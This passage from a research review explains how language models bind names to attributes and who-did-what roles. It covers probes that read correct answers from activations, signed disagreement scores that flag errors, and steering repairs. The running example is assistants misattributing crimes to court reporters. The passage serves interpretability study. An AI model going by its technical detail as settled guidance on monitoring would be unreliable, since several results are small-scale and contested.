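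The formula, fitted to the smallest Gemma model on a task about musicians, predicted probabilities that matched the model's with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The paper calls this "95% agreement", but it is not the share of answers predicted correctly. A formula with only positional retrieval, which points to exactly one entry, scored 0.44. Giving every entry the same probability scored higher, at 0.50, because the positional formula assigned all the probability to one entry that was often wrong.

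### Why errors land on neighbouring entries

The bell curve gives some support to the entries on either side of the right one. Suppose that the answer is in entry 10 and σ is 2. Entries 9 and 11 then get 88% as much positional support as entry 10, and entries 8 and 12 get 61%. If σ is 0.5, as it might be near the start of a list, the adjacent entries get only 14%. (These widths are invented.)

The curve widens in the middle because the model's vectors for those positions are hard to tell apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to read an entry's number from the activations. The first and last entries were easy to identify, but the middle ones overlapped, increasingly so as the list got longer. Similarly, Feng and Steinhardt had found that moving two binding IDs close together lowered the model's accuracy to about 50%, which is chance with two pairs.

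Normally the model uses lexical and reflexive signals to distinguish the right entry from its neighbours. When the researchers made these signals point to words that weren't in the list, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the entry the positional signal indicated.

Another possible cause of neighbour errors is that information about one person remains in the vectors for the next. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that while Qwen3-32B processed the description of one character, a probe could also read the previous character's traits. Changing this leftover information had virtually no effect on the model's answers when it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character's name was, but it did affect the answer to "Who came after Alice?" The model therefore seems to keep the previous person's traits separate from the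 current person's, at least in simple lists.

Longer texts make binding harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the entries. Lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. But in a separate comparison, the number of entries mattered more than text length.

Models also combine the methods in different proportions. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) applied a similar patching test to 29 combinations of task and question. Positional retrieval explained 46% of the answers from Qwen2.5 72B, while lexical and reflexive retrieval together explained about 25%. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 29% and 32%, and another 35% of answers matched none of the three methods. A formula fitted to one model may therefore predict another model's mistakes poorly.

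The number of name-attribute pairs a model can handle in a prompt varies widely. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave open models lists of names with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. They measured the number of pairs at which accuracy fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion weights, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for later ones. Size alone didn't guarantee a higher number, since the older Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 across sizes from 410 million to 12 billion weights. Large commercial models can probably handle more pairs, but the study didn't include any.

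When binding fails, the wrong answer usually comes from the prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small open models one value for KEY1 and another for KEY2, separated by long stretches of filler, and asked for KEY1. In 65 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the distance, the model gave another of the possible values, often the more recent one, instead of something unrelated. On a news page, this kind of mistake would attach a real crime to the wrong name, which is harder to spot than an invented crime.

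### What makes binding emerge in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see what makes them develop binding IDs. Each input contained two pairs and a question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so a network couldn't answer by memorizing pairs.

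To check for binding IDs, the researchers averaged the vectors at the final name, separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. They then subtracted the first average from the vector at the final name in a question about the first pair, and added the second average. A network that uses binding IDs should then give the other person's attribute. They measured the share of prompts where this happened, called the flip rate, with names they had not used to compute the averages.

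The flip rate was 100% with varied training data. It fell to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and to 44% when every token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute. Changing the architecture made no such difference. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100%. Li and Webb concluded that the diversity of the data, rather than the design of the transformer, is the main reason these mechanisms emerge.

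A related task shows why correct answers alone are not good evidence of such a mechanism. Networks had to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB. When the vocabulary was small and each token always played the same role, they scored nearly 100% on familiar material. They failed when the researchers reversed the roles at test time, because they had learned where each token usually appeared instead of the pattern.

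Large language models train on extremely varied text, so a failure to develop binding is unlikely to be why they mistake reporters for criminals. The text about one reporter can still be monotonous, but this only loosely resembles the experiment, which restricted the whole vocabulary and involved names and attributes, not reporters and convicts.

### One reporter and four defendants

Suppose that a search assistant retrieves this invented page:

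> By Mara Voss. Four people learned their verdicts on Monday. Otto Lind was convicted of fraud. Ines Carr was convicted of arson. Paul Dray was convicted of theft. Nora Falk was convicted of assault.

The experiments suggest which mistakes are most likely:

| Question | Right answer | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What was Ines Carr convicted of? | Arson | Fraud or theft, from the entries next to hers |
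| Who was convicted of theft? | Paul Dray | Ines Carr or Nora Falk |
| What was Mara Voss convicted of? | The page mentions no conviction | Fraud, the first crime after the byline |

In the first two mistakes, the model confuses one defendant with another. These mistakes should be rare with four defendants, and more common in a list of twenty or when the assistant puts several court reports into one prompt.

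The mistake about Voss is role confusion, and its explanation is more speculative. Lexical retrieval leads to the byline, which contains no crime. If the model then relies on position, as it did in the experiment when the other signals pointed to missing words, it may choose the crime closest to her name. But in that experiment the word was missing from the list, whereas Voss's name is on the page. The researchers also didn't ask about people who had no attribute of the right kind, so the experiment can't show how often a model would correctly answer that the page mentions no conviction.

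Anyone with an open model could test this by shuffling the defendants and moving the byline to the end. If the crime attributed to Voss changes with the order, position is probably responsible. If the model always outputs "fraud", an association from training is more likely. Crowding does not explain the James Keene case well, because the article dealt mainly with one other offender.

### Why "Ann loves ale" doesn't test for role confusion

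Every entry in the list about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim contains the same verb. Once the model has found Tim's entry, "tea" is the only possible answer, so the model never has to use the word "loves". Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the verb and put a colon between each name and its task. The other tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* have the same limitation, because all the entries in a prompt state the same relation, even when they contain three items, such as a musician, a style and an instrument.

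A model could therefore score 100% on these lists and still label a reporter a criminal. Take the sentences "Mara Voss reported on fraud. Otto Lind committed arson." The correct binding pairs Voss with fraud and Lind with arson. If someone asks which crime Voss committed, a model that uses only these pairs will answer "fraud", because it ignores how the name and the crime are related.

Testing for this requires prompts in which the same person has different relations to different things. Bogdan and Lindsey used prompts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Alice appears with both food and drinks, so only the verb shows which one she prepares.

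Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A model could reach 75% by storing one of the two links for each object and guessing the other. Larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also regularly gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer versions, mostly succeeded.

When the researchers put each fact in its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", most models were almost perfect. This is good evidence that they use the verb, because the pairs of words alone still couldn't settle the answer. The difficulty in the original version seems to come from linking two people to one object at the same point in the text. A sentence like "Voss covered and Lind committed the fraud" would have the same structure, as would many longer sentences in court reports, although nobody seems to have tested those.

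Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found signs of how a model keeps relations apart. Their texts gave several facts about each person, for example that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors at these cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation:

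| | Comes from | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The model then received an example to copy, such as Sean and Phoenix, and had to give the matching city for Jose, which was Austin. Steering the model along the relation direction lowered the score of the right answer and raised the score of the answer for the next relation, here Berlin. Changing the relation alone can therefore change the answer, so binding in these models involves more than a tag for each pair.

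Relations with similar meanings had similar representations. For example, "works as" was close to "serves as" and far from "hates being". If the same is true of court reports, a model might mix up "charged with" and "convicted of" more easily than "reported on" and "convicted of", which is the mix-up that would count as role confusion.

Dai and colleagues used machine-written texts and did not study how a model handles someone who is named in the text but takes no part in the relation, such as a reporter in a byline. Their examples also link people to places and jobs, so they can't show whether a model keeps track of which of two people did something to the other.

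## Whether models represent who did what to whom

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but describe opposite events. The lawyer is the agent (the one who acts) in the first sentence and the patient (the one acted on) in the second. A model that only linked the lawyer, the author and the saving would represent both sentences the same way. Binding IDs, the tags that connect a name with its attribute, might not distinguish them either, since both people belong to the same event.

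Word order alone doesn't show who did what. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author comes first but the lawyer is the agent. The model has to combine the order of the nouns with the sentence's construction. The errors about Brian Hood and James Keene involved a similar distinction, between an informant and the person he informs on, who appear in the same sentences.

### A sum of words and a grid of roles

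If a model's vector for a sentence were just the sum of its vectors for "lawyer", "saved" and "author", it would be identical for both sentences, because the order of addition makes no difference. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested an older idea called a tensor product representation, which multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. Leaving out the verb:

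sentence = lawyer ⊗ agent + author ⊗ patient

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid. Suppose that the vectors for "lawyer" and "agent" are both (1, 0), and those for "author" and "patient" are both (0, 1). "The lawyer saved the author" then becomes:

| | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 |
| Author | 0 | 1 |

In "The author saved the lawyer", the 1s are in the other two corners. A later layer could identify who did the saving from the agent column.

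Zhang and McCoy fitted grids of this kind to the vectors at the full stop in the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The grids accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the vectors. However, the agent came first in every sentence, as in "The actor will see the chef", so the vectors may encode only which noun came first.

### Sentences that share roles or grammar

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separated roles from word order. They wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each:

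| Variant | Same roles as the base? | Same construction? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No |
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No |

They measured how similar each variant's vector was to the base sentence's, usually at the full stop. If roles mattered most, the passive sentence about the author would be closer to the base than the sentence that swaps the two people.

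In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the base than the passive sentence was. The researchers estimate that this would hold for 77 to 91% of similar sets of sentences in Llama 2 7B, and for at least 95% in BERT, the oldest model. By contrast, people who rated pairs of sentences on a scale from 1 to 100 found the passive sentence much more similar to the base than the swapped one.

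Despite this result, the models may still have represented the roles, but as a small part of each sentence's vector. The vector also contains information about grammar and vocabulary, and a passive sentence adds "was" and "by".

To look for a smaller signal, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 constructions. These ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man." They trained a classifier to tell from a pair of vectors whether the same person was the giver in both sentences, then tested it on constructions it had not seen. It was usually right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on average with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions.

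The roles were clearer in BERT's attention, where the same kind of classifier reached 79% accuracy using only how strongly one attention head connected the words of each sentence. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions. For comparison, about 70% of human participants rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles.

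BERT's attention covers later words as well as earlier ones, unlike that of the models behind chatbots. The analysis depended on this, so the researchers could not repeat it on the other three models. All four models are small and old. The largest, Persimmon, has 8 billion weights and dates from 2023. None had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Other experiments suggest that predicting text teaches a model something about roles, but not all it could learn. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained even smaller models on Wikipedia text and asked questions such as "Who took a walk?" Their largest model had 57 million weights, not counting its vocabulary. With its layers frozen, it scored 44.7 out of 100 for picking out the right words, compared with 26.1 for an untrained model and 65.8 after full fine-tuning.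 The researchers still adjusted the vectors for individual words in the frozen model, so its score somewhat overstates what it had learned from Wikipedia.

### Newer models in six languages

Some recent models handle simple role reversals perfectly. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested eight models that process images and text, using sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla. Given only the text of sentences that put the patient first, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B identified the agent correctly every time in all six languages. MiniCPM-V-4.5 was right for only 11.4% of the English sentences and 1.4% of the Turkish ones, as if it usually took the first person mentioned to be the agent.

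Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 36.4% in German, the language Martin Bernklau reported in, and 100% in the other five languages. Each language had only 22 to 24 such sentences, and nobody has shown that Copilot had the same weakness. But a model that gets roles right in English may need testing in the article's language.

### A readable workspace

A model's correct answers don't show where it represents who did what to whom. Knowing the location could help catch a false statement before the model writes it, and a recent method for reading a model's activations looks promising for this.

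In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose that models hold the concepts they are ready to put into words in a small part of the residual stream. To find it, they slightly change an activation and measure the effect on the model's scores for every word it might write, now or later. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Comparing an activation with these directions produces a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses, and they call the part of the residual stream it reads the workspace.

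Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared on the list before the model wrote it. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also split the vector for a concept into two parts, one inside the workspace and one in the rest of the residual stream, and swapped each separately. Swapping the part inside the workspace put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, although it held about 93% of the vector's variance.

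A list of words has no grammar, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has connected them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the workspace contains information about those connections in some other form.

### The doctor and the lawyer

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace records roles, using Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote sentences in sets of four, so that a person was agent or patient and came first or second. After each sentence, they asked who had performed the action and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

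score = log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer))

The score is positive if the model favours the doctor and negative if it favours the lawyer. This is one of their examples, with the question "Who treated someone?":

| Sentence | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
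| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The model favoured the right person every time, but it was much less certain when the lawyer gave the treatment, probably because doctors usually treat people and lawyers don't.

The scores give a rough estimate of how much role and association each contributed. They average +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the lawyer is. The midpoint, +3.44, is the model's bias toward "doctor" regardless of role, and the role moves the score about 5.13 up or down from there. The role therefore outweighs the association in this example. If the bias had been greater than 5.13, the average score would have been positive even when the lawyer gave the treatment. A strong association between a reporter's name and a crime could outweigh the reporter's role in the same way.

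### Role information outside the workspace

The full test used 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to read a person's role from activations about three-quarters of the way through each model. They compared the whole residual stream with the part in the workspace, which they built from the 16 best-matching word directions. Any 16 directions hold less information than the whole stream, so they also tried 16 random ones. The table shows how often the probe was right at the end of the sentence, where guessing would score 50%:

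| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Probes could read the roles almost perfectly from the residual stream, and removing the workspace hardly changed that. Probes that read only the workspace did slightly worse than probes that read random directions. More flexible probes did not help, so the workspace is unlikely to contain the role in a form that a linear probe would miss.

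The near-perfect scores come from probes trained on the same pair of people they were tested on. When the researchers trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on another, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, even when the probe used the whole residual stream. They attribute this drop to their probe setup, because the drop occurred for every source of information. At the person's own name, the probe did carry over to new pairs, but with only 59 to 64% accuracy. The evidence for a general "agent" signal that works for any two people is therefore much weaker than the table suggests.

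Qwen named the right agent for only 79.0% of the sentences, although a probe could identify the role for 98.9%. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the difference still suggests that a model can encode who did what and then answer wrongly, which was one of the three candidate explanations for role confusion. Bogdan and Lindsey likewise found information in a model's activations that the model did not use when answering direct questions.

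Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering. In the example with the lawyer, the average scores for the two roles are 10.25 apart. A push that changes whom the model treats as the agent should shrink this gap. If a push only makes "doctor" a more likely answer, all four scores rise and the gap stays the same. Steering shifted the answers of both Gemma models, but it changed the gap no more than pushing along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This is weak evidence that the workspace plays no part in assigning roles, because the pushes may have been too weak. When the researchers tested their editing method by trying to swap one person for another in the workspace, it barely affected any model's answers.

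### The exception in Gemma-3-27B-IT

In another test, the researchers deleted the ten most active word directions at the person's name. Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles fell from 99.0% to 74.0%, but it still scored 92.0% when asked which person matched a professional cue. Deleting random directions caused almost no damage specific to its answers about roles. The result held with three versions of the lens.

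Deleting the workspace did no such damage in Qwen. In Gemma-3-12B, answers to both kinds of question got worse, so the researchers could not attribute the damage to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, and it is also larger than the other Gemma model, so the experiment can't show which difference explains its result.

In the model that was the exception, the probe still scored only 57.4% on the workspace, so the exception doesn't show that the roles are readable there. The model may need to identify the people in its workspace before it can work out their roles elsewhere. Whether or not that explanation is right, the workspace can affect the answer even if an observer can't predict the answer from it.

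### What a list of concepts would miss

Suppose a company checked a search assistant's answers about the court reporter Mara Voss with a tool that lists the concepts active in the model. The tool could list "Voss", "convicted" and "fraud" for both the true sentence "Mara Voss reported on the trial of Otto Lind, who was convicted of fraud" and the false answer "Mara Voss was convicted of fraud."

The true sentence would probably add "Lind" and "reported" to the list, but looking for those words wouldn't solve the problem. "Otto Lind reported on the trial of Mara Voss, who was convicted of fraud" would produce the same list and still accuse the wrong person. Flagging every case where a reporter's name appears with a crime would catch the false answer, but also nearly every accurate description of a court reporter's work.

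The basic lens covers only single-token words, so an unusual surname might appear in pieces or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one tool among several and don't claim it is enough to monitor a model.

A detector for role confusion would work better if it read the whole residual stream, where the role information is. It would also need to work for people who weren't in its training examples, because the probes in this experiment did poorly on such people.

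### Reporting verbs, quotations and bylines

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's activations distinguish the author of a report from the person it is about. In the experiments on roles, both people take part in a single action, such as saving or treating. A court report involves at least two actions, because Voss is the agent of "reported" and Lind committed the fraud. A model could correctly record that Voss is an agent but connect her to the wrong verb.

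Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information either as something they had learned or after the words "Someone said that", and measured how far it changed their estimate of a related claim. For example, information about a nearby water festival should lower a model's estimate that wet ground was caused by rain. In 13 of 15 model setups, the estimate moved further in the right direction when the information was presented as fact, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. The models therefore respond to a reporting verb, but because "someone" is anonymous, the experiment can't show whether they would attribute the reported event to the speaker.

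Quotation has received more attention. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) examines specialised models that match quotations in novels to the characters who speak them. One training method made the models' vectors separate quotations by different speakers more clearly. A model must identify who spoke to get a reporter's role right, but these models were trained specifically to do that. The paper doesn't test what they would infer about a speaker from the subject of the quotation.

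Classifiers for harmful language make an error closer to role confusion. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how they can attribute hateful or false views to people who quote them in order to oppose them. The writer gets the blame for someone else's words, as Bernklau did for other people's crimes. However, a classifier only labels a text as harmful, while a chatbot has to state who did what.

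Chatbots can also drop the speaker entirely, as *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found, but that study didn't examine the models' activations.

The four-sentence design would adapt well to reporters. After each of these sentences, researchers could ask an open model "Who was convicted?" and compare the probabilities of "Voss" and "Lind":

| Sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Mara Voss was convicted in a trial that Otto Lind reported on. | Voss |
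| Otto Lind reported on a trial in which Mara Voss was convicted. | Voss |
| Mara Voss reported on a trial in which Otto Lind was convicted. | Lind |
| Otto Lind was convicted in a trial that Mara Voss reported on. | Lind |

Researchers could first fine-tune copies of the model on different numbers of invented articles by Voss about fraud trials. If her byline creates a misleading association, the midpoint of the scores should shift towards "Voss" as the number of articles grows. If the articles instead make the model worse at using the words "reported on", the gap between the two roles should shrink. A probe on the same sentences would show whether the correct role could still be read from the model's activations when it named the wrong person.

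## Detecting and repairing wrong links from the model's own activations

If a probe can read the correct role while the model gives the wrong answer, a company could flag answers that disagree with the probe, or use the probe's reading to correct them. Nobody appears to have tried this with reporters and convicts. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tried it on a simpler problem, in which models had to find the task that a prompt assigned to a word.

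Each prompt listed eight pairs of an entity and an "obligation", such as "lamp: open" (an invented example), followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and then a question such as "The task for lamp is:". The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They counted the highest-scoring of 25 possible action words as the model's answer.

The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights, three times each. Each run used 600 prompts, split into three equal groups. They trained linear probes at every layer on the first group, chose the best layer on the second, and measured the results on the third. If they had chosen the layer and measured the results on the same prompts, a layer that did well by chance could have inflated the score.

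On the prompts that a model got wrong, the probe identified the right word 32.1% of the time on average, which is 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight listed words. The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few errors to measure. The probe's accuracy ranged from 7.7% for Pythia-410M to 65.3% for OPT-1.3B.

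Ravulapalli and colleagues call an error "legible" if a probe can still recover the right answer. Most errors were not legible. The probe was also wrong about two-thirds of them, and some of its correct readings must have been lucky.

### Changing only the question

The probe might have succeeded without using any pairing, for example by detecting which action words were in the prompt or which came last. To check, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of its eight entities in turn. A probe that used only the list would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probes' answers did depend on the question, and they scored 37.1 points above that baseline on average. Only the Pythia-410M probe did no better than chance.

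This control includes questions that the models answered correctly, so it is less direct evidence about their errors. A similar control for role confusion would use the same news article to ask first about the reporter, Mara Voss, and then about the convict, Otto Lind. A useful probe should detect a conviction only when the question is about Lind.

The probes did little better than guessing on the models' errors in two harder versions of the task. In one version, a later instruction replaced an earlier pair, and in the other, a pair applied only within a stated part of the prompt. News articles contain similar complications, such as a conviction that an appeal court later overturned or an accusation that appears only in a prosecutor's speech.

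### Unused or outweighed

When a model answers wrongly, a probe that reads the correct answer from its activations doesn't show where the model went wrong. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample that also works for Voss and Lind. Suppose that, when asked who was convicted, a model always gives "Voss" a score of 0, and gives "Lind" −1 if Lind was convicted and −2 if Voss was. It always answers "Voss". A probe on its activations could identify the convicted person every time the model is wrong, but so could anyone who looked at the score for "Lind". The correct information reached the output but was too weak to change the answer.

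To see which had happened in a Pythia model, they trained one decoder on its final activations and another on its scores for the possible answers. On 193 errors, the decoders were right 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six words listed in these prompts. The comparison is therefore too weak to settle the question.

The 2026 study *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* gives a clearer case of unused information in very small models. The researchers asked for the shape of the object on the right, a kind of question they had left out of training. Some models gave the shape on the left in up to 87% of the cases where the two differed. A probe could still read the correct shape almost perfectly, yet changing that shape hardly affected the answer.

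### The signed disagreement score

Ravulapalli and colleagues turned the comparison between probe and model into a warning score:

c = (probe's confidence) × (2 × [probe = output] − 1)

The square bracket equals 1 if the probe and the model give the same answer and 0 if they don't. Suppose a probe is 80% confident that Lind was the person convicted. If the model also answers "Lind", the score is 0.8 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.8. If it answers "Voss", the score is 0.8 × (2 × 0 − 1) = −0.8. A lower score means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

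The sign matters because the probe can be confident and correct when the model's answer is wrong. Without the sign, the wrong answer "Voss" would get the same high score of 0.8 as the right one.

The researchers evaluated the score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared the score with the model's own confidence, defined as the gap between its two highest logits. The signed score raised the AUROC by 0.079 on average, with an interval of 0.036 to 0.126, so it would put about 79 more of every 1,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the right order. The probe's confidence without the sign raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

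A simpler measure did nearly as well. Predictive entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability across the possible answers:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is 0.69 when a model gives two answers 50% each, and 0.06 when it gives them 99% and 1%. The signed score beat entropy by 0.025 on average, but the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.078, so there may be no real advantage. The difference also varied by model, from a gain of 0.205 for OPT-1.3B to a loss of 0.133 for Pythia-410M.

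Entropy requires only the output probabilities, not labelled examples or activations, so it seems sensible to try first. But it works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. A strong association between a reporter and a crime might produce a wrong answer with low entropy, in which case a probe could be more useful. The experiment didn't test this, because it used random pairs, for which the models had no misleading associations from training.

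### Steering towards the probe's answer

The same researchers then used the probe's reading to change the answer. Their repair has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each possible answer over the training prompts.
2. On a new prompt, note the model's answer and the probe's answer.
3. If they differ, find the direction from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's.
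4. Push the activation at the end of the question in that direction by half its own length, then run the remaining layers.

The method doesn't need to know the right answer, and it does nothing when the probe and model agree. The researchers tested it on eight models, using prompts with six pairs and 256 distracting tokens. Accuracy rose by 16.8 points on average, with an interval of 6.6 to 28.0. The table shows five of the models:

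| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 3% |

A push of the same size in a random direction repaired only 2 to 18% of errors, so most of the benefit came from the direction.

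Across the eight models, steering made between 3% and 36% of the originally correct answers wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally answered 32 of every 100 questions correctly. Steering corrected about 21 of its errors but made about 12 of its correct answers wrong. A search assistant with the same trade-off would make fewer mistakes overall but wrongly accuse some people it would otherwise have described correctly.

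The researchers also steered towards the known right answer to test whether the probe or the steering was the problem. This repaired 94% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors, so the main problem in that model was the probe. It repaired only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's errors, so even a perfect probe would not have helped much there.

A separate replication used four pairs and no distracting text. The probes beat guessing on the errors of all eight models, but steering worked well only in the Pythia family. Steering repaired 24.5 to 59.3% of errors in the four Pythia models and at most 18.9% in the other four, which had 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. In those four, even steering towards the right answer repaired only 13.0 to 37.8%. The replication didn't tune the steering layer and strength for each model, which may partly explain the weaker results.

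Steering with a poor probe can lower a model's overall accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the repair on saved versions of Pythia-1.4B from different points in its training. After 8,000 training steps, steering towards the right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, but steering towards the probe's answer repaired only 56 and lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, steering towards the probe's answer repaired 174 of 271 errors.

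Writing the probe's answer into the prompt before the question also raised accuracy, by an average of 20.5 points across six models. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which steering had barely helped, gained 40.7 points, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already accurate, lost 5.3. This method is closer to what a search assistant could do. The assistant could add "Mara Voss reported on this trial" to its prompt and answer again, provided the probe had identified her role correctly.

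### Why steering failed in other experiments

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in medicine. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which were hazardous. The model flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases (45%), although a probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

To correct the missed cases, they steered the model along the difference between its average activations in cases it had caught and those it had missed. The strongest steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases (24%) but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught (6%). Weaker steering corrected five cases and caused five new misses. In another test, they activated 20 features associated with hazards, and no answers changed.

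Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior, calculated by subtracting the 45% detection rate from the AUROC. The two numbers measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. A better program for classifying the model's answers also raised the model's measured detection rate to 73%.

The mix of cases may also have raised the probe's score. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, almost all harmless. A probe that learned only to tell the doctor's cases from the real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting hazards, so the 0.982 may overstate how much medical knowledge the model had but didn't use.

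The repair in *Legible Failures* had advantages that may explain why its results differed from those of Basu and colleagues. It pushed towards a particular answer for each prompt, whereas theirs pushed in the same direction for every patient. It also needed to change only one word, which was already in the prompt, while the medical model had to make a judgement and explain it in free text. However, nobody has run both methods on the same task.

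A general push towards correct answers also failed on trivia questions. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested it at six strengths on seven models, and it corrected none of the models' errors. The same push cannot supply a different missing fact for each question, and the models may never have learned some of the facts, whereas the prompt in the binding task always contained the answer.

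Steering can also damage other information a model needs. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of the 29 steering setups reliably helped. About 88% of the direction that marked these errors overlapped with a general direction for right and wrong answers, and erasing the error signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

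Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. Steering worked better along directions close to the difference between two average activations. This doesn't explain why *Legible Failures* succeeded, because Basu's and Roy's teams also steered along differences between averages. The finding does suggest that developers should not simply reuse a probe's weights to steer a model.

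Sadeghi and Becker also steered three models towards declining to answer questions about obscure facts. This made the models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept repeating the same wrong answer. If bylines create a strong false association, a model would probably repeat the resulting error.

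### Reading whole statements from activations

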